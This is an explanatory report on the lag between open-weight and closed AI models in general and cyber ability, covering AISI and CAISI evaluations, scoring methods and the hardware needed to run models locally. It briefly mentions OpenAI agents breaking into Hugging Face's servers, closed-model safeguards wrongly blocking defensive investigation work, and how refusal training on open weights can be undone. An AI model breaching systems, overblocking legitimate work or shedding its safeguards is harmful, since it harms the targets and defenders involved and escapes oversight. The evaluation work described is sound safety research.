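# How fast open-weight AI models improve, and how long a cyber evaluation stays valid

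## What are open-weight models, and what does a cyber evaluation claim?

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the long process of adjusting these numbers. Models usually have billions of parameters, according to CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The largest models have many more. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

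Developers differ in whether they publish a model's weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and lets customers send requests to a service it runs, so Claude is a closed model. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model because Moonshot published its weights, which anyone can download, run and change. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper when he spoke to CBS News. He said some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others give you one that "you just get to take home".

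"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open-source". *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) applies a stricter definition of open-source, which requires the developer to publish the training data and code as well. Most open-weight models don't meet it. Licences also vary. Kimi K3's licence permits use, modification and redistribution, but certain businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed. Neither point matters much for security, since the weights are enough to run the model and a licence does not stop someone willing to break it.

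### What a download allows

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests commercial AI models for national-security risks. (NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its reports from the summer of 2026 use the older name.) In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released its best model, GLM-5.2, with open weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. Because CAISI sent no queries to Z.ai, the company had no technical means of watching the tests or stopping them.

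That independence is most of the appeal of open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, described the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host a model privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work for the price of the computing. The developer cannot alter or retire a model that a business depends on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. An earlier AISI post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, adds that open release brings wider scrutiny and a less concentrated market.

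Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face wanted to reverse-engineer the breach, but the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that such models strengthen defence. Anthropic did not sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

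The risks come from the same independence. A developer that runs its own model can monitor requests, screen them with classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous content), ban users and tighten its safeguards after an incident. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons; it banned the accounts and reported them. Moonshot could not do this for a copy of Kimi K3 running on someone else's machine. The copy would keep the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that removing harmful material from the training data can resist later malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences that developers add after training. AISI still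 does not think any current method guarantees safety.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, because copies already on private machines keep working. A developer that misjudges an open-weight model can stop further downloads, which slows the spread, and offer a safer successor in the hope that people switch. It cannot restrict the model or take it offline, as it could with a closed one.

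### Why the lag is read as preparation time

The most capable models on AISI's tests have consistently been closed, so a dangerous ability tends to appear in a model its developer can supervise some months before it appears in an open-weight model, which nobody can supervise. AISI calls this interval a "preparation time" for defenders. A software company with access to the best closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own products before attackers can search for those flaws with a comparable model and no oversight. In 2026, the interval for cyber ability was four to seven months on AISI's tests, and six to seven months according to a finding listed on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI.

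The lag does not exactly measure how much time defenders have. Defenders can start only when they get access to the closed model, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that access may not be enough if the safeguards treat defensive work as an attack. Some misuse of closed models is also possible during the lag, as the Claude case shows. Testers compute the lag from pairs of existing models, so it describes past progress. AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

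### Two kinds of cyber test

Showing that one model has caught up with another requires measuring both. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Testers mostly measure cyber ability with narrow tasks and cyber ranges.

A narrow cyber task is a self-contained exercise in one security skill, usually a "capture the flag" challenge, a format that comes from security competitions. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that testers hide a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the model scores if it returns that string. In a harmless example from AISI's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* documentation, the model has to find three user accounts, some of which may be hidden or deleted, that the designers created inside a sealed-off test environment. Grading is easy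 because a computer only has to compare two strings, but it is crude because a model that comes within one step of the flag gets the same zero as one that never got started. Testers therefore often read the logs as well.

AISI's own suite has 96 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level, "technical non-expert", suits someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge. The highest, "expert", usually requires at least ten years' experience in the field. To compare new models with old ones in July 2026, AISI used 70 of the tasks, only eight of which were at expert level.

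A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack, each step building on the last. Ghanem points out that in a typical capture-the-flag challenge, every machine is visible to every other and there are few false trails. A range has separate zones and dead ends, and information found in one place matters in another. His example is a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of the network that reveals the layout of other parts; the model has to notice it and use it later. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

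Testers can score a range by the number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. But when a model stalls, AISI cannot tell from the step count whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure doesn't show that it is weak with industrial systems. "The Last Ones" begins after the attacker has gained entry, and has no active defenders. Ghanem said in early 2025 that evading monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check, but in the summer of 2026 the range still had no penalty for setting off alarms.

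### The parts of an evaluation

The tasks are only one part of an evaluation. CAISI's cyber evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows the others.

| Part | In the evaluation by CAISI |
|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.2, in a compressed version that Z.ai itself appears to serve to users |
| Task set | ExploitBench (41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser) and CTF-Archive (based on 285 capture-the-flag challenges) |
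| Harness | A standard agent loop: the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues |
| Budget | 300 messages per ExploitBench task; one million "weighted tokens" for CTF-Archive |
| Safeguards | The model's own refusal training left in place |
| Date | 8 July 2026 |
| Conclusion | Cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026 |

A change in any row can change the score. For example, CAISI and AISI measure budgets in different units. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and CAISI counts all the tokens a model writes, plus 23 per cent of the distinct tokens it reads and 2 per cent of the total it reads. Suppose a model writes 500,000 tokens and reads ten million, of which one million are distinct. By CAISI's count it has used 930,000 tokens (500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000) and is close to its limit. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million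 tokens and mentions no such weighting, so a reader cannot compare the two limits directly.

Different versions of a model can also share a name. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview, which completed the range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Anthropic then supplied a newer version under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

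The safeguards row matters most when an evaluation compares closed and open-weight models. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it as CAISI tested it, without system-level safeguards.

### What the model did, what it could do, and what anyone can do

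Readers of an evaluation, and sometimes its writers, slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is about what a particular model did in a particular test. For example, AISI claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. Without any one of those conditions, it would be a different claim. Reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark can also differ. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24 per cent, without explaining the difference.

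A claim about what the model could do at its best goes further. Elicitation means drawing out that best performance with better tools, larger budgets or extra training, and routine tests do only some of it. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that results stay comparable over time, but says the cap understates what the strongest models can do. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

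For open-weight models, it is harder to bound how far the best possible performance exceeds a test result, because outsiders can retrain the model. AISI made no special effort at elicitation in its July comparison and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models as a result. CAISI tested no modified versions of GLM-5.2. AISI argues that to estimate the worst case, auditors need full access to a model and must retrain it as a malicious user might, rather than only send it questions and read its answers.

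The broadest claim is about what anyone with open-weight models can do. It depends on every such model in circulation, what people have built around them, and who can afford the hardware. Policymakers and defenders usually want to know this, but no evaluation of a single model can establish it.

The three claims go out of date at different speeds. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model "when it was released" on 16 June 2026. One month later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, at first without the weights. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. CAISI's statement about GLM-5.2 remains true because it covers only the time of release, but it was outdated as a limit on what open-weight models can do once Moonshot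 published Kimi K3's weights.

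## How far behind are open-weight models in general ability, and how is that measured?

The closed frontier is the best closed models at a given date, and the open frontier is the best open-weight models. Researchers measure the distance between them as a lag or a score gap. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models on one date. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the frontiers and the score gap is the vertical distance.

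The time lag and the score gap between open-weight and closed models can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 points on 1 January 2025 and 110 a year later, when the best open-weight model reaches 100. The lag is then 12 months and the score gap is 10 points. During 2026, closed models improve steadily, three times as fast as in 2025, and end the year at 140. The best open-weight model ends the year at 125, which closed models reached in the middle of the year. The lag has halved to six months, but the score gap has grown to 15 points.

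A single release can change the score gap without changing the lag in months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro a day later. CAISI (2026) scored both on a scale of general ability, where GPT-5.5 got 1260 points and V4 Pro got 800. The next-highest model in CAISI's table, Claude Opus 4.6, got 999. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 back, the score gap in that table would have been 199 points instead of 460. The lag would have been about eight months either way, because the closed model that V4 Pro matched was GPT-5, from August 2025.

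### How CAISI turns test results into points

Averaging percentage scores across tests would hide much of the difference between those models. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on problems from PUMaC, a maths competition for school students, because the problems had become too easy to show a difference between them. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

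CAISI instead uses a method inspired by item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed for exams taken by people. From one table of right and wrong answers, IRT estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. (A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks.) Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

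p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Its chance of success approaches 100% as its ability rises above the difficulty, and 0% as its ability falls below. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results. In May 2026, those results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales the published abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, and a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

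GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 should solve a harder task, which V4 Pro solves 10 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of the time, and an easier one, which V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time, about 99 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore appear as a gap of 51 percentage points or 9, depending on how hard the test is.

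CAISI gives each of the two scores a 95 per cent interval of 28 points either way, which is small compared with the 460-point gap between them. The assumption that one number can describe a model's ability is a bigger source of doubt. If it held exactly, GPT-5.5 would have the same advantage in maths as in abstract reasoning, and the results above suggest it doesn't. V4 Pro's score of 800 is in effect an average over five subjects that CAISI weighted equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and maths. Different tests could give V4 Pro a different score and a different lag.

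### Epoch's index and its rule for ties

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says it does this because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task and the test no longer distinguishes between them. To connect older benchmarks with newer ones, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each, which gives a model's expected score at any ECI value. On the May 2026 version of the scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has 126 points, GPT-5 has 150 and GPT-5.5 has 158.

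The time an ECI point represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The rate for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. A 7-point gap would therefore equal 14 months at the slower rate and 6 months at the faster one.

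In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B rated on a par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

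Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and a score gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11). For each day in the period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher than an older frontier model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having caught up.

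That rule is lenient because an open-weight model can have the lower score and still count as level. DeepSeek-V2 did so under a similar rule in the earlier study, with 125 points to GPT-4's 126. An open-weight model also passes more easily when its score is less certain, so poor data on open-weight models can shorten the measured lag. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag Epoch measures rises from four months to six.

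The strict and lenient rules can give different lags for the same model, as with Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale, while Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 has not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag on release day was at least five months. Under the lenient rule, the two may well count as level because their margins of error overlap widely, and the lag would then be measured only from the release of the next closed model that is clearly better.

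As a rough check, dividing the eight-point score gap by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months, much closer to the strict figure than to the headline one. This is also close to CAISI's July 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Some of the apparent disagreement between Epoch and CAISI therefore comes from how Epoch treats ties.

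The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is shortest when a strong open-weight model comes out, and it grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Epoch averages over all days, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts only the release days of the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that had beaten every open-weight model before them. It uses the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines a set of hard benchmarks into one score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, a level that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had first reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model on the index at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 trailed it by a sizeable 9 points despite the short lag.

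### Why V4 Pro was two months behind on some tests and eight on others

In DeepSeek's published test results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. Based on CAISI's scores, Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task were about three times V4 Pro's.

Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek did not inflate its results. CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, almost exactly as DeepSeek's data implied. CAISI and DeepSeek differed in their choice of tests, as a selection of results from CAISI's evaluation shows.

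| Test | Public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive (cyber challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% | 79% |

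V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the others. CAISI built PortBench and has kept it private. CAISI also used ARC-AGI-2 tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. Researchers call such tests held-out because developers cannot train on them.

One possible explanation is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then repeat what it has seen, which would raise its scores on public tests but not private ones. Contamination doesn't explain why V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public.

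Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without showing it the questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how a developer can build practice environments that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark. Training in them makes the model better at that kind of task, and perhaps only that kind. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks.

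A third explanation came from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, which used outside data to put the lag at four to eight months. The four-month figure came from the Artificial Analysis index. The eight-month figure, an upper bound, came from time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. UK AISI suggested that developers outside the leading group might be optimising more heavily for popular benchmarks, and that open-weight models might struggle more with long tasks that require many steps and tool use.

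V4 Pro's results fit the idea of tuning better than trouble with long tasks. The model did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of short puzzles, but well on SWE-Bench Verified, which requires working through a body of software with tools. DeepSeek's own report featured none of CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Some of this pattern would appear even without tuning, since companies like to publish the tests on which their models do well. But GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI measured it at 75 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, not far below the 79 per cent of the older Opus 4.6. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

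A test from September 2026 is useful here because few developers are likely to have trained for it. Epoch AI asked models questions about 60 photographs of three IKEA furniture builds at various stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The test is small and covers one rather narrow skill, but the seven-month gap is closer to CAISI's figures than to those from the popular benchmarks.

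### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI states in its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that it committed to its benchmark suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it did not choose them because V4 Pro had scored badly on them, as sceptics might suspect of a US government body.

A suite fixed in advance can still be unbalanced. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, but V4 Pro's abstract reasoning result came only from ARC-AGI-2 and its cyber result only from CTF-Archive. Two of the nine tests V4 Pro took therefore carried two-fifths of the weight, and it was weak on both. CAISI also estimated the CTF-Archive score from a sample of the tasks. Someone who cares mostly about science and maths could reasonably consider V4 Pro much less than eight months behind for their purposes.

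Because PortBench is private, developers cannot train on it, but outside researchers also cannot rerun it or check it for faulty tasks. Readers have to trust CAISI's account of it, much as they have to trust DeepSeek's account of how it ran its own tests. ARC-AGI-2 gives some reassurance, because an organisation outside the government built it and V4 Pro fell short by about as much there.

CAISI's charts also compare countries, not closed and open-weight models. For 2026, Chinese models are a fairly good proxy for open-weight ones. In Epoch AI's table from May, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, compared with 149.1 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, which the Chinese company Alibaba offers only through its own interface. American companies also publish open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but its score of 140.8 was well behind those of the Chinese leaders. The proxy would not work for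 the summer of 2024, when the leading open-weight model was Meta's, and it would stop working if a Chinese developer no longer published the weights of its best model.

### Closed models that outsiders cannot test properly

All these estimates compare models that researchers could test, and date each model by its release. Closed developers sometimes withhold a stronger model for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because of this, and because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks.

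Developers can finish training a closed model months before they release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training ended. They also estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days after Claude Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Dating models from the end of training instead of from release would put closed models at each level of ability months earlier. Open-weight developers also need time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays would add to the lag.

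Even released models can be hard to measure. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, the model either refuses or passes it to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the service customers get. Outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 at all, according to the same article, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

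Missing data can also make open-weight models look further behind than they are. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to give an ECI score to gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2, another recent open-weight model. It warned that the lag probably looked larger than it was.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The estimates so far use different tests and different rules.

| Estimate | Tests | How the lag is counted | Lag |
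|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Average since January 2023; near-ties count as caught up | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | From a closed release to the first open one that matches it | 4 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | METR time horizons | As above | At most 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine tests in five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the closest US model | About 8 months |
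| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Average for January to May 2026; near-ties count | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, just after release | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Nine tests in four subjects | GLM-5.2 against the closest US model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Photographs of furniture | Open-weight against closed models | About 7 months |

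Most of the variation in the last column comes from differences in the middle columns, so the last column is a poor guide to the trend. Comparing estimates from the same organisation is safer, though the methods behind those estimates also changed.

Epoch AI's results give little reason to believe that the lag has changed. Epoch describes its new estimate of four months as slightly more than the three it found before, but the earlier interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The new score gap of 8 points is also well within the earlier range of 0 to 14. Between the two estimates, Epoch also switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

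Brand and Lambert (2026), writing in May in the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarised CAISI's result as a widening gap. In July CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only six months behind, which suggests the gap was narrowing. But the July suite no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did poorly. I expect its removal to help an open-weight model with similar weaknesses, so the two-month narrowing may partly reflect the change of tests.

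The clearest evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from popular public benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to 2 to 3.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open-weight models need to catch up halves with each era of AI development. They chose different benchmarks for each era because old tests no longer separate new models. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

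Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the more recent one depends on which model marks the start of the latest era. Although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, Cloutier and colleagues date the era of agents from Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so if the era starts there, the time fell by less than half, from 8.5 months to six.

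The history looks different on less familiar tasks. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and its designers ran it on models going back to GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, their 2025 post, reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch's index placed that same model level with the best closed model of its day. Eleven months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models, no open-weight model, including the May 2025 version of R1, had caught up with them on WeirdML. The post tentatively concludes, from few data points, that the gap was not shrinking.

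The argument resumed in July 2026 with Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader comparison of text answers. Kimi K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, though they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so those scores would imply a lag of weeks.

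Moonshot itself said that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that K3 seemed brittle in a way that suggested tuning to benchmarks. He gave this as an impression, without measurements, and as a co-founder of Anthropic he is not a neutral judge. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI covered only K3's cyber ability, so it cannot settle the question for general ability. In Epoch's furniture test, published two months after K3's release, open-weight models were still about seven months behind.

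Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and most estimates of the lag in 2026 are well below that, so it has probably shrunk since 2023. UK AISI found that the lag narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that its direction since then depends on the tests used. In later evidence, the lag has fallen on the benchmarks that developers follow most closely but shows no clear trend on tests they could not prepare for. For general ability in 2026, about six months is a reasonable working figure, with three or four months on popular benchmarks and seven or eight on unfamiliar tasks.

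## How soon does frontier ability run on hardware that a person or small group can own?

Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but they are too large for any gaming computer. The best open-weight models' lag behind the frontier therefore applies only to people with enough hardware to run them, and people with less hardware wait longer for the same ability.

AI models run fastest on graphics cards, which do many calculations at once and have their own fast memory. A person at home might own one consumer card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, or its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost less than $2,500 in August 2025. A small firm or a keen hobbyist might own a small server with around 100 GB, built from several gaming cards or one professional card. A laptop with 128 GB is in the same class, though its memory is slower. People can also rent data-centre machines,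 which link many cards such as Nvidia's H100, each with 80 GB.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's weights depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

Many models use 16 bits per parameter. Quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, commonly reduces this to 4.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
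|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Consumer card (24 GB) |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | Consumer card (32 GB) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 58.5 GB | Small server |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB | Data-centre machine |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Several data-centre machines |

Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights would fill 18 H100 cards. Other large open-weight models need less memory, but still far more than a home computer has. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters according to Tunguz (2026), so its weights need about 490 GB at 4 bits.

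A model also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results for every token it reads or writes, so the cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI calculated what fits on a consumer graphics card with 8,000 tokens of text. A 27-billion-parameter model needs 13.6 GiB for the weights, 6.6 GiB for the cache and 2 GiB for other software. (A GiB is about 1.07 GB.) The total of 22.2 GiB only just fits on an RTX 4090. The limit for an RTX 5090 is about 40 billion parameters.

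Longer texts lower those limits. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would expand the cache to 15 GiB. Under Epoch's other assumptions, the largest model that fits would then have about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090 and about 11 billion on an RTX 4090. Some techniques shrink the cache, but a long cyber task is still harder to fit on a consumer card than a quiz question, because the model has to keep code and logs in its context. A model's full advertised text length may also not fit on the same card as its weights (AI Engineer, 2026).

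### What quantization and mixture-of-experts designs cost

Quantization rounds a model's weights so that each takes fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the model loses some precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, puts the typical loss from 4-bit quantization at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best model that fits on a 128 GB laptop gained 37 points on that index between May 2024 and May 2026, or about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, the typical loss sets a laptop user back by up to two months.

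Heavier quantization is possible if some parts of the model keep more bits than others. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need 142 GB at 4 bits. A programmer known as antirez published a version that stores most of the weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8. This version is 81 GB and fits on the laptop, but it loses slightly more quality.

Mixture-of-experts designs mainly save time. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into "experts", and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which is what "A3B" refers to. But all the experts must stay in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token.

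The time saving comes from reading less memory. To produce one token, the computer must read every parameter the model uses for that token. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters, that is about 40 GB per token at 70 billion parameters and 4 bits. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip can read 546 GB a second, so it runs such a model at only 8 to 12 tokens a second. The same chip runs gpt-oss-120b at 40 to 60 tokens a second because that model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token.

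Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit laptops, which have plenty of fairly slow memory. On a graphics card, where memory is fast but scarce, a dense model often makes better use of it. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), the dense Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the index, the same as the family's 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The family's 35B A3B model scored 37. Users can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, but this usually makes the model much slower.

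### Better small models

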